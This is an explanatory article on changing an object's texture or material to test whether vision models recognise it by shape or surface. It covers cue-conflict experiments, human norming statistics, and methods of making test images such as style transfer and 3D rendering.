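# Changing an object's texture or material to test how vision models recognise it

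## What changing an object's surface can show

Surface substitution tests what visual information an image-recognition model uses to name an object. The experimenter keeps the object's shape but replaces its surface, for example by showing an elephant in clear glass instead of grey wrinkled skin, or a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. People can still name the object easily. Baker, Lu and colleagues noted in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) that recognising a glass elephant on a desk takes no effort, although real elephants are never glass or four inches high. The method shows whether a model that names ordinary elephants correctly also answers "elephant" for the glass one, or gives another answer such as "vase".

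In ordinary photographs, an elephant's outline and skin appear together, so a model could reach the same high score by using either or both. Testing it on more such photographs won't show which it uses. Training doesn't separate them either, because a network can learn to use anything that predicts the label. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, named the two main explanations the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. On the shape hypothesis, a network combines edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. On the texture hypothesis, patches of surface matter more than overall form. High accuracy is consistent with both, and also with some use of the background, since networks can beat chance even on pictures with the object removed.

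### Shape, texture and material

A cue is any property of an image that carries information about what the object is. Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" only for properties of objects and "feature" only for what a network has learned, which avoids much confusion.

Shape means the contours that describe an object's form. These include the outline (global shape), the edges inside the outline, and small parts such as a handle or the tip of a trunk (local shape). The inner edges can be the main way to tell two objects apart. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of an iPod and a comic book, which have nearly the same rectangular outline but differ in what lies within it.

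Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay roughly the same across a region, so one patch of fur or brickwork looks much like another. Kim and colleagues use honeycomb as an example because it remains recognisable when cut into small pieces of different sizes. The border between texture and shape is not sharp. A single bottle has a shape, but Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) define texture more broadly, to include fine surface detail in general, so two studies of "texture" may be removing somewhat different things.

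Material is what a surface appears to be made of, including how it reflects and transmits light. Clear glass, for example, has hardly any pattern of its own, and viewers recognise it from highlights and the distorted view of whatever lies behind it. Making an elephant look like glass therefore changes far more than its texture. Colour is a separate cue, though most surface replacements change it too.

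The canonical appearance of a kind of object is its usual colour, texture and material. These vary much less within some kinds than within others. Baker and colleagues contrast leopards, whose fur is fairly consistent from one animal to the next, with sofas, which come in any upholstery.

### How a model arrives at a name

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so it cannot answer "a glass ornament in the form of an elephant" unless that entry is on the list. Baker and colleagues tested convolutional networks that chose from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional network applies small local filters across the whole picture. Its early layers respond to tiny regions, later layers combine their outputs over larger ones, and the last layer gives a probability for each category. A vision transformer cuts the picture into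 patches and combines information across them, but as a classifier it ends in the same kind of list. The category with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, Geirhos and colleagues show a standard network's output as 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat, with the rest spread over other categories.

A vision-language model takes images together with text and names an object in one of two ways. Models such as CLIP convert the picture and a set of candidate captions into lists of numbers, then pick the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Conversational models convert the picture into a form that a language model can process alongside a written question, and the language model then produces an answer word by word. Conversational models can describe the object and its material in one sentence, but their answers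 also depend on the wording of the question and on what they learned from text, so a wrong name may not come from the visual part of the system.

### Changing the surface and nothing else

The test is a controlled experiment. The experimenter takes a picture of an elephant, for example, and makes a second version in which only the skin differs. The pose, outline, inner edges, lighting, background and the question put to the model stay the same. If the model answers "elephant" to the original and "vase" to the altered version, the new surface is the only possible cause. One pair proves little about a model, so the experimenter repeats the comparison with many objects and surfaces.

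Found photographs do not let researchers change an object's surface while keeping everything else the same. Baker and colleagues collected twenty photographs of real glass figurines from the internet. A figurine differs from an animal in a wildlife photograph in its material, its setting and whatever details the glassmaker simplified, so any of these could cause a wrong answer. They also pasted the texture of one object onto the silhouette of another, such as a golf ball's texture onto a teapot's silhouette. This preserves the outline exactly but removes the edges inside it, which are as much a part of the object's shape as the outline is.

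Even a perfect edit both removes an object's usual surface and adds another. Baker and colleagues note that their glass figurines lack the animals' natural texture and also have the surface properties of glass. If a model labels a glass elephant "vase", the cause may be the missing skin or the added glass. Showing the same elephant in several surfaces, including a plain matte one that suggests no particular category, can separate these explanations. If the model fails on glass but succeeds on matte grey, the missing skin did not cause the error.

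Pictures of objects with plain surfaces can look unlike the photographs a network was trained on. Researchers call this change in the general look of images a domain shift, and networks tend to do badly under it whatever the images contain. Geirhos and colleagues worried that it confounded their tests with silhouettes and line drawings, since a network could fail on those because they look unfamiliar, even if it can use shape. They therefore used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. These images look more like photographs, and the network's answer, "cat" or "elephant", indicates whether it relied more on shape or texture.

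### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

A cue-conflict image measures which of two cues a model prefers when they indicate different categories. Burgert and colleagues argue that a model can prefer a cue because it is more salient, even if it isn't the cue the model depends on in ordinary pictures. In the images of Geirhos and colleagues, the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.

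Burgert and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a cue by how much accuracy the model loses when they suppress that cue. They suppress texture by smoothing away fine surface detail while leaving most contours in place, and shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them, which leaves the texture.

That comparison requires the two edits to be equally severe, and Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that nothing guarantees this. A blur and a spatial distortion have no common unit, and a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the model relies on the cue and how much useful information the edit destroyed. Measuring the change in the pixels doesn't help much either. When Jiang and colleagues shift a picture sideways by five pixels, two standard measures of preserved shape fall sharply,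 although the object is exactly as recognisable as before. This problem explains much of the disagreement between the two groups, who reach opposite conclusions about convolutional networks.

Sensitivity is how well a model identifies the right category from one cue, regardless of how it handles the others. Kim and colleagues show why it needs its own measurement. If one model gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right, and another gets 80% and 20%, shape makes up four fifths of the correct answers for both. A score based on that ratio is the same for both models, though the first recognises almost nothing. The ratio can also rise without a model getting better at shape, if it gets worse at texture.

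These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model can identify an elephant equally well from its outline alone or from a patch of its skin. Removing either cue barely lowers its accuracy, so its reliance on each is close to zero, even though its sensitivity to each is high. Suppose also that, when shown a cat with elephant skin and required to give one name, the model answers "elephant" nine times in ten. An experimenter who ran only the conflict test would correctly report a strong texture bias, while one who ran only the removal test would correctly report that the model can do without texture.

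Surface substitution can serve all of these purposes, depending on the new surface. Giving an animal another animal's fur puts shape and texture in conflict, which tests the model's preference between them. With a neutral surface, the drop in accuracy from the original picture measures how much the model relies on the object's usual surface. The remaining accuracy indicates how well the model can recognise the object by shape, provided it can't identify the object from the background.

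### The latency problem

If the model answers "vase" when shown the glass elephant, the network may still contain usable information about the shape of elephants, but a stronger cue may have overridden it. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, because the shape information would be latent.

After the glass figurines, the researchers tested outline drawings and then solid black silhouettes to reduce competition from other categories. The area inside an outline is as white as the area outside, so it favours no rival category. If the glass had been masking information about shape, correct answers should have returned once it was gone. The researchers also examined the probabilities of labels below the top answer. With 1,000 categories, chance gives each label 0.1%, so a probability well above that for "elephant" across many pictures would be a sign that shape had some influence,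 even where "vase" came first.

Both checks are sensible, but neither is decisive. A model may fail on outline drawings because of the domain shift that worried Geirhos and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues, citing earlier work on networks' inner layers, add that these layers may still encode shape when the output follows texture. Researchers can test for this by training a small, separate classifier on the network's internal activity. If the classifier recovers the shape category, the information is present, but the network may not use it.

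Correct answers also need careful interpretation, because a model might recognise an elephant from its whole form or from the curve of the trunk alone. Baker and colleagues object that earlier tests favouring shape had not separated the two. They also distinguish what a trained network uses from what a network could learn to use under different training. Changing surfaces to test an existing model gives evidence about what that model uses.

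### When shape fixes the kind

In these tests, recognising an object by identity means naming its kind ("elephant"), not picking out a particular animal. Counting "elephant" as the correct answer for the glass elephant assumes that shape determines the kind. Baker and colleagues justified this by convention, taking the correct name to be the one a human observer would give. That seems fair for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but less obviously fair for a conversational model that truthfully answers "a glass ornament".

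The assumption is reasonable for a teapot. Teapots can be made of china, iron or glass, and they are teapots because the spout, handle and hollow body together let someone pour tea. *Beyond the Shape of Things*, a study of how infants learn nouns, explains more generally that an object's shape and function usually go together, so shape is a good sign of category. It also notes that shape can mislead, as with slippers that look like rabbits.

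Shape alone is not enough to tell an orange from a ball, because both are round. Replacing the peel of an orange with stitched leather produces a picture of a ball, so a model that labels it "ball" is correct, and an experimenter who counts that label as a failure to use shape has scored it wrongly. Kim and colleagues take account of this by sorting categories into those that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and those they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral.

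The idea that shape governs names and the term "shape bias" both have a source in child psychology. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small, blue, U-shaped wooden object and told them, "This is a dax." According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the experimenter then brought out seven more toys, some of the same shape but larger or smaller, some made of cloth or sponge, and some of a different shape. The experimenter asked whether each was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) report in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* that two- and three-year-olds and adults extended the word to objects of the same shape despite differences in size or texture. Their own subject, a Border Collie named Gable, went by size after ten minutes with a new word and tended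 to go by texture after 39 days. Although Gable is only one dog, the results suggest that the task itself doesn't force anyone to answer by shape.

In *Naming in young children* (1996), Smith, Jones and Landau report that children rely on shape mainly when naming solid, rigid things, and that they also attend to texture or colour when the object has eyes or is not rigid. The finding therefore supports naming by shape more strongly for the teapot than for the elephant. Children also show this shape bias when deciding which objects share a name, but not when judging which objects are alike.

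Researchers later applied the term "shape bias" to image models, and the cue competing with shape changed. Geirhos and colleagues mention earlier work in which the term meant that a network favoured shape over colour, while in their own experiments it means favouring shape over texture. The task also differs from the children's, which was to extend a word they had just heard to things they had never seen. A cue-conflict image presents a trained network with two categories it has already learned from many photographs.

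## Choosing objects and surfaces that can be told apart

Giving an object a new surface always removes some evidence of what it is, and sometimes so much that nobody could identify it. A model's failure on such a picture is not evidence about how it uses shape. An object is visually distinguishable when the visible evidence is enough to tell it from its background and from the other possible answers. This depends on both the picture and the answer list, so the same elephant may be distinguishable with one surface or list but not with another.

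### What has to be visible

The object has to stand out from its background. A knitted elephant stands out on a white floor. If an elephant with gravel skin stands on gravel, its contours are all still in place but can't be seen, because a contour is visible only where something changes across it. Segaert, Nygård and Wagemans (2009) created an extreme case of this in *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of kinetic contours*. They filled the outlines of everyday objects and the area around them with random dots, so that nobody could make out the objects in a still picture. People could identify them once the dots on one side of the outline began to move. Clear glass poses a milder version of the same problem, because most of what a viewer sees through it is the background. A glass elephant needs highlights, dark edges or a patterned backdrop that it visibly distorts.

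The texture should also leave the edges inside an object's outline visible, because a busy pattern can hide them. For example, Kim and colleagues argue that the original shape is no longer recognisable in two of the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, a keyboard with elephant texture and a bear with clock texture.

The shape that remains must also distinguish the object from the other allowed answers. A teapot seen from the side passes if the other answers are "cup", "vase" and "bottle", but an orange fails if one of them is "lime". Therriault, Yaxley and Zwaan explain that even theories that base recognition on edges give colour a role in cases like this, and also for things with no fixed shape, such as laundry and chewing gum. It is hard to judge by intuition which objects will pass. When Wagemans, De Winter and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of everyday objects on the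 basis of silhouette and outline versions*, asked many people to name everyday objects from their silhouettes and outlines, the success rate ranged from 0% for some pictures to 100% for others. Viewpoint also matters, because when a teapot's spout points at the camera, its body hides the handle and the remaining shape could be a bowl with a lid.

The new surface has to look different from the object's usual one. Strawberry skin looks nothing like an elephant's skin, but grey concrete may look similar to it, so a model that answers "elephant" to a concrete elephant could still be relying on that similarity. The same surface can also be odd on one object and normal on another. In a conference poster, *Material appearance affects object recognition*, Kilic, Schmidt and colleagues showed objects from eight categories in brass, cardboard, cobblestone, giraffe fur and strawberry. Of these materials,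 brass would be odd on a vegetable but normal on a trumpet.

Some objects have no usual surface to depart from. In *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, Tanaka and Presnell (1999) measured how strongly people associate objects with a particular colour. They gave 30 students ten seconds per object to list three visible features, then asked for each object's typical colour. Everyone gave orange as the typical colour of a carrot, and 80% had listed it as the first feature. For a chair, 90% gave brown, but nobody had listed it first. They called an object high in colour diagnosticity if people both agreed on its colour and thought of that colour first. An experimenter could use the same two measures for materials.

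The choice of surface also depends on whether the test scores answers that name the texture's category. A conflict test does, so people must be able to identify that category from a patch of the surface alone. Giraffe fur is suitable, but plain brown fur isn't, because it could belong to a bear, a dog or a beaver. If the test doesn't score texture answers, the surface shouldn't suggest any category on the answer list. Matte grey is usually suitable, but cardboard is suitable only if the list doesn't include "carton" or "box".

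Finally, the details must still be visible in the picture the model receives. Many image models take a square of only 224 pixels a side. A photograph 2,000 pixels wide shrinks about ninefold, so a seam six pixels wide ends up narrower than one pixel. A giraffe's patches remain visible at that size, but the pores of orange peel don't. The resizing software matters too. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), warns that when a picture of fur or stripes is resized by two different methods, a model's similarity score for the two results can be surprisingly low. An experimenter should therefore resize the original and the altered picture in the same way, and look at the small versions before running anything.

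### Six candidate objects

The table applies these conditions to six objects, assuming a neutral new surface.

| Object | Shape that remains | Rivals with much the same shape | Can shape alone identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Sphere | Any ball, a bare globe | No |
| Tennis ball | Sphere, perhaps with a seam | Any ball, an orange | Only if the seam stays visible |
| Globe | Sphere, perhaps on a stand | Any ball, if the stand is missing | Only with the stand |
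| Carrot | Tapering root, perhaps with leaves | Parsnip, long radish | Only if the list omits the rivals |
| Teapot | Round body, spout, handle, lid | Some kettles | Yes, from the side |
| Elephant | Trunk, large ears, thick legs | Other kinds of elephant | Yes, unless the list splits elephants by species |

Spherical objects can't be told apart by shape once they are given the same surface. Suppose the list contains "orange", "tennis ball" and "globe", and the experimenter covers all three in matte grey, leaving out the seam and the stand. The three pictures are now the same, because a picture of an isolated ball doesn't show how big it is. No method of answering can be right more than one time in three on average, so a model that used shape perfectly would score 33%, and the experimenter might report this as a failure. Other surfaces don't help. Knitted wool makes all three look like a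 ball of wool, and leather makes them look like a sports ball, as it did with the orange in the earlier example. The experimenter could accept any round object as correct, but that would only test whether the model can recognise roundness.

The tennis ball also shows why norms are worth collecting. *The use of conceptual components in language production* gives the tennis ball and the banana as examples of objects whose colour may be a core part of the concept. But only 60% of Tanaka and Presnell's students gave yellow as the tennis ball's typical colour, and 37% listed that first.

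A globe is identifiable with its stand, but a model may be recognising only the stand. A second picture, with the stand and no sphere, would test this.

Whether a carrot is a useful test object depends heavily on the surface chosen. With cream-coloured skin it looks like a parsnip, so "parsnip" is a correct answer. If it is blue instead, it resembles no other vegetable, and people still accept it as a carrot, though more slowly.

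The teapot and the elephant are the safest choices because each has several distinctive parts, and few other things share the combination. Elephants also have a consistent natural skin, so almost any replacement is a real change. Teapots already come in many materials, so only something like fur or strawberry skin is clearly new.

### How much people need the surface

Experiments with people support this ranking, at least roughly. In one, reported in a conference abstract, Kilic and colleagues (2025) rendered three-dimensional scans of animals and vegetables in various natural and manmade materials. Participants had to respond as fast as they could to animals in one block of trials and to vegetables in another, and hold back for anything else. They responded more slowly to vegetables in the wrong material than to vegetables in their natural one, but material made no such difference for animals.

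They suggest that vegetables have simpler, less informative shapes than animals, using the carrot and the fish as examples, and that people rely on the surface when the shape leaves doubt. That's plausible, but the abstract gives no response times, and comparing animals with vegetables doesn't isolate shape complexity because the two groups also differ in other ways, including how consistent their colours are. Some of the delay could also be hesitation over whether a brass carrot counts as a vegetable, though people could hesitate over a brass fish for the same reason. The poster lists 30 participants and ten objects in each of its eight categories, so it may describe a larger version of the experiment. Its more cautious conclusion is that shape, material, familiarity and other factors interact.

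Tanaka and Presnell's older study gives some figures, though only for colour. Participants read a name for a second and a half, then saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether it matched. For objects with a strongly associated colour, they took on average 612 milliseconds when the colour was right, 667 when the picture was grey and 718 when the colour was wrong. For objects without one, the times were 630, 635 and 662, and these differences were not statistically reliable. The study included both of Kilic's examples. The wrong colour slowed responses to the carrot by 207 milliseconds, from 544 to 751, and to the fish by 16, from 604 to 620. These are averages for single pictures, so the exact gap is weak evidence.

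The wrong colour mainly slowed people down. Errors rose only from 2% to 5%, so people could still recognise nearly all the objects. But the task was easy, because the mismatched pictures showed things that differed from the named object in both shape and colour. For "carrot", the mismatched picture was a pepper, so people never had to tell a recoloured carrot from something with a similar shape, such as a parsnip.

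Tanaka and Presnell also tried to rule out weak shapes as the whole explanation by choosing two groups of objects that people recognised about equally fast in grey. The colour effect remained. It seems that a surface can matter either because the shape is uninformative or because people strongly associate the object with that surface. Both tend to be true of vegetables. In a further experiment, the researchers blurred the pictures, which damages shape but spares colour. Blurring slowed everyone down, but it did less harm for objects with a strongly associated colour. This is more direct evidence that surface helps when shape is poor, although the difference was reliable across participants but not across objects. Of the objects used in the classification, naming and matching tasks, only carrot, corn and lemon were consistently faster in colour than in grey.

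Later work mostly agrees that colour helps more with objects that have a strongly associated colour. In *The Contribution of Color to Object Recognition*, Bramão, Faísca and colleagues summarise their meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants. The benefit of colour, measured as d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.43 for these objects and 0.18 for the rest, though the smaller figure fell just short of statistical significance. They also describe an experiment by Rossion and Pourtois, who coloured a standard set of 260 line drawings and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how strongly people associated an object with a colour and how much colour helped them name it. According to the same review, Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision*, found that colour helped less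 with typical pictures of a food than with untypical ones, which is another reason to choose a clear, familiar view.

People also do worse on recoloured carrots, so a model that does worse on them isn't necessarily departing from human behaviour. The experimenter needs to know how much worse people do on the pictures used in the test.

### Measuring distinguishability with people

The simplest check is to show the altered pictures to people who haven't seen the originals and ask what they see. Someone who has just looked at a photograph of a teapot may recognise the furry version from its pose or its place on the table. For the same reason, each person should see only one version of each object. They should also see the picture at the resolution the model receives, enlarged if necessary.

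The experimenter has to decide beforehand which names count as correct. In their naming task, Tanaka and Presnell accepted "robin" for a bird but rejected "fruit" for a banana as too general. Their participants read a list of the objects first, which is reasonable in a study of speed but would make altered pictures seem easier to identify than they are.

Small groups give rough estimates. If 18 of 20 people name a picture correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

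Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. For each picture, take every possible pair of raters and find the share of pairs who gave the same answer. If eight of ten people say "elephant" and two say "rhinoceros", 58 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, or 64%. Averaging this share over all pictures gives the observed agreement, P. For the agreement expected by chance, Pe, take each category's share of all the answers given, square it, and add up the squares. Then

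κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If observed agreement is 0.70 and answers are spread evenly over six categories, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 1/6 and kappa is 0.64. Kim and colleagues computed kappa separately for shape and texture, using answers from 88 people who each classified 100 pictures.

Kappa doesn't measure whether the raters are right. If all ten people call the leather-covered orange a ball, they agree perfectly, but the picture is useless as a test of "orange". Kappa also summarises a whole set, so a good overall value can hide a few unusable pictures. Researchers therefore also need to check the naming accuracy for each picture.

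When the doubt is about one particular distinction, a two-alternative test is more precise. The experimenter shows two pictures, say a furry teapot and a furry kettle, and asks which is the teapot. Guessing gives 50% correct. The usual way to express the result is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two kinds of picture measured in units of the viewer's own uncertainty:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct).

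Here z converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution falls. The √2 comes from a simple model of the viewer. Each picture gives the viewer an impression of how much it looks like a teapot. The strength of this impression varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is d′ higher for the teapot. The viewer picks the picture that gives the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the viewer is right equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d′/√2. Solving for d′ gives the formula.

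At 76% correct, z is about 0.71 and d′ is about 1. This is a weak distinction, because viewers are still wrong about one time in four. At 95% correct, d′ is about 2.3, a more sensible minimum for a test set. A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so researchers commonly replace zero errors with half an error before calculating it.

The formula applies only when the viewer sees both pictures. If the viewer sees one picture and chooses between two names without favouring either, the multiplier is 2 instead of √2, and the same 76% gives a d′ of about 1.4. The two multipliers are easy to confuse when comparing studies.

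Comparing a picture that contains the object with one of the background alone shows whether the object stands out, and comparing the original picture with the altered one shows whether the change of surface is visible.

If people fail these checks, a model's failure on the same pictures means little, because the pictures may lack the evidence needed to recognise the object. A network might still pick up something that people miss, so human failure doesn't prove that a picture is uninformative. But we can no longer call the model's answer a mistake, because the correct name was supposed to be the one a human observer would give.

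### What the image encoder keeps

If people can tell two objects or surfaces apart in a picture, the picture contains enough evidence to distinguish them. A vision-language model may still fail, because it works from a list of numbers that its image encoder produces from the picture, and that list may have lost the relevant detail. Researchers often compare two such lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in exactly the same direction.

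*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that look clearly different but that CLIP's encoder represents almost identically. It detected visible differences automatically with a second encoder, DINOv2, which learned from images without text. Pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2 were kept and called CLIP-blind pairs. A benchmark of such pairs covers nine kinds of difference, one of which is colour and appearance, with 15 pairs for each. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions (*un²CLIP*, 2025).

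Further training helps, but perhaps not by much. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusted three versions of CLIP to represent images more as DINOv2 does. Accuracy on the benchmark rose by two to three points, which seems too small a gain to support the paper's claim that the method "greatly overcomes" CLIP's shortcomings.

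*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) presents a benchmark of picture pairs that differ in a detail that changes the correct answer. The pairs have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, but a human study confirmed that people reliably notice the difference.

The researchers behind the CLIP-blind pairs looked for CLIP's worst cases, so the pairs don't show how often encoders lose differences that people see. Two encoder outputs with a similarity of 0.95 can also still differ slightly, and another part of the system could use that difference. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives good evidence of this. CLIP often does badly at matching a picture to a caption when the match depends on which object has which colour. For this paper, researchers made crowded scenes, half of which contained an odd object, such as a red sphere, while the other objects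 shared only its colour or only its shape. They trained a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output to detect the odd object, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. The encoder had kept the combination of colour and shape, and the trouble arose in matching the picture to text.

The same check works for surface substitution. If a model confuses furry teapots with furry kettles, and people don't, the experimenter can train a linear classifier on the encoder's output for some of the furry pictures and test it on others. If the classifier can't tell teapots from kettles either, the detail needed to separate them may be missing from the output, or it may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Either way, the wrong name isn't good evidence that the model registered the shape but relied on the surface.

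## Making images that change the surface and keep the shape

Once experimenters have an object and a surface that people can tell apart, they can make the image in several ways, from filling an outline with a pattern, which takes seconds, to building and photographing a real object. Every method also changes something besides the surface by accident, perhaps the background or the edges inside the outline, and a model may fail because of that change.

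### Filling a silhouette with a texture

The simplest method fills an object's silhouette with a texture. Geirhos and colleagues used it in a control experiment. They started with photographs of objects on white backgrounds and used tracing software to turn each object into a solid black silhouette. They then replaced the black pixels with pixels from a texture image and left the background white. They rotated each of 48 textures to ten angles, which gave them 480 texture images.

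A person has to check the tracing, because software can't distinguish a gap that should be filled, as in a car wheel, from a hole that should stay, as in a doughnut. The researchers looked at every silhouette and corrected some by hand.

The background stays plain and the outline stays exact, but the inner edges disappear, as they do in Baker and colleagues' golf-ball teapot. The shading disappears too, and the pattern doesn't curve around the body, so the result looks like an elephant cut out of wallpaper. The experimenter can restore some of the inner edges by multiplying the texture by the original photograph's brightness, but this also restores some of the original skin texture, because wrinkles are differences in brightness too.

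The amount of visible texture depends on the object. A bicycle frame shows much less than a bear's body, perhaps too little for anyone to identify the texture. Some textures also contain whole objects, so a bear filled with a texture of packed bottles may have complete bottles inside it. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these images don't clearly separate texture from shape, and that the results are much harder to interpret than those from style transfer.

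### Neural style transfer

*Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) introduced a way to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make their main cue-conflict images, replacing the painting with, for example, a picture of elephant skin.

The method compares images using VGG-19, a trained convolutional network whose weights stay fixed. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the network's responses to it match two targets, one from the photograph (the content) and one from the texture image (the style).

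The content target comes from a single, fairly late layer. Each filter in the layer gives a response at every position in the picture, and F_ij is the response of filter i at position j. The algorithm records these responses for a photograph of a cat, then penalises the new picture for the squared differences between its responses and the recorded ones. The responses preserve information about position, so the ears stay roughly where they were. But late layers respond to objects and parts more than to exact pixels, and many pixel patterns produce similar responses, so both the fur and the contours can change. Gatys and colleagues report that the method alters edges and colours to agree with the style. When they took the content target from an earlier layer, more of the photograph's fine structure survived, but the painting's texture looked merely blended over it.

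The style target is a set of Gram matrices, one for each of five layers. The entry for filters i and j is

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

where k runs over every position in the picture. Suppose that filter 1 responds to wrinkles, filter 2 responds to grey, and there are only four positions. If both filters respond at positions 1 and 3, their responses are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and G_12 is 2. If both respond at positions 3 and 4 instead, G_12 is still 2. But if the wrinkles are at positions 1 and 3 and the grey is at 2 and 4, G_12 is 0. The matrix records which features occur together, and how strongly, but not where. The same three researchers had explained the reason for this in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). A texture is by definition much the same everywhere, so a description of it should ignore position.

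The algorithm usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss.

Usually no picture matches both targets perfectly, so the ratio α/β determines the compromise. In Gatys and colleagues' examples, a ratio of 0.1 leaves the photograph easy to recognise with only a little of the style, while 0.0001 produces a sheet of texture with hardly any of the photograph left. Because the ratio controls how strong the shape cue is, experimenters should use the same ratio throughout and report it.

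The colour of the texture image carries over because filters in the earliest layers respond to colours and simple edges. Matching their Gram matrices makes the new picture copy those colours, so the cat with elephant skin is also grey. Gatys, Bethge and colleagues (2016) describe two remedies in *Preserving Color in Neural Artistic Style Transfer*. The first transfers only the light and dark, then restores the photograph's own colours. The second recolours the style image beforehand so that the average and spread of its colours match the photograph's. The first method preserves the colours exactly, but they no longer line up with the pattern, so a single brushstroke can have several colours. It is still useful for a surface test, because a ginger cat with wrinkled but still ginger skin tests texture separately from colour.

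Small shapes carry over from the style image because filters in deeper layers respond to larger structures, such as an eye or a dial, and the Gram matrix records these wherever they occur. Gatys and colleagues say that rendering a picture in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* always produces structures that resemble the stars. In the colour experiments, the reflections on the river in another van Gogh painting reappeared as vertical yellow stripes in a picture of a farmhouse garden. If the style image shows dozens of clocks, the new picture will contain pieces of clock face. A model that labels a bear with clock texture "clock" may therefore be recognising small shapes, although the test counts its answer as based on texture.

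The texture covers the background because the Gram matrix sums over the whole picture and doesn't record where the object ends. Masks can reduce this. Gatys, Ecker and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer*, multiplied the filter responses by a mask for each region, such as sky or ground, and matched a separate Gram matrix for each. Shrinking the mask to fit each layer often left ground texture in the sky, because filters near the border respond to both sides. Guiding only the responses whose whole field of view lay inside the region worked better. For a surface test, it is easier to cut out the finished object with its original mask and paste it onto the original background, which also restores the outline.

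Gram matrices may also fail to capture what people mean by a texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had assigned to 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or woven. They computed Gram matrices with 12 networks and used a clustering program to sort the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices. Knowing a picture's group gave at most about 2.7 bits of information about its human label, roughly half of the 5.5 bits needed to identify it. This is a reason to have people check the textures, but I don't think it shows that style transfer fails. The experiment tested whether Gram matrices group different pictures as people do, while style transfer only requires that two pictures with nearly the same matrices look alike.

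Geirhos and colleagues made five images for every pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so they left those out when calculating bias. They chose the pictures at random within each category, and a substantial fraction of the resulting images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Random pairing is a fair way to avoid favouring either cue, but the experimenter has to check afterwards which images are usable.

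### Rendering a 3D model in a new material

Rendering gives the experimenter much more control. The object is a mesh, a set of small flat faces that describe its surface, and the experimenter can change the material without moving the faces. In *MatPredict*, Chen, Son and Kusari (2025) combined 18 kinds of indoor object with 14 materials this way to train networks to estimate materials, but the same procedure suits recognition tests.

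The material comes as a set of texture maps. Each map is a flat image that stores one property of the surface, such as its base colour, its roughness or how metallic it is. To apply the maps, software cuts the mesh into pieces and flattens them, so that every point on the object corresponds to a point on the flat images. A renderer then calculates how much light reaches the camera from each point. Chen and colleagues give the standard equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

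L_out = L_emitted + Σ_n f_r · L_n · cos θ_n.

The sum runs over the light sources. L_n is the light arriving from source n, and θ_n is the angle between the direction of that source and the line perpendicular to the surface. The reflectance function f_r gives the share of the arriving light that leaves towards the camera. It depends on the directions of the source and the camera, and it differs between clay and polished metal.

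Some maps affect shape as well as surface. A normal map changes the direction each point appears to face, so a smooth teapot can seem to have dents. A height map records bumps, and some renderers use it to move the surface, which changes the outline. To keep the shape fixed, the experimenter should turn off this displacement and use normal maps only for fine grain.

The scale of the pattern is another choice. Chen and colleagues show a fabric pillow at five scales, from a fine weave to a visibly coarse one. In *PhotoShape*, Park, Rematas and colleagues (2018) fitted realistic materials to thousands of 3D chairs. They did not know the scale of the materials, so they set a value for each by hand. Chen and colleagues use a formula that gives smaller objects more texture pixels per metre. They say they aim for comparable real-world detail, but the formula seems to put about as many threads across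 a teacup as across a wardrobe. This would be useful in a recognition test because the pattern stays visible on objects of every size, though threads of a fixed real size would look more natural.

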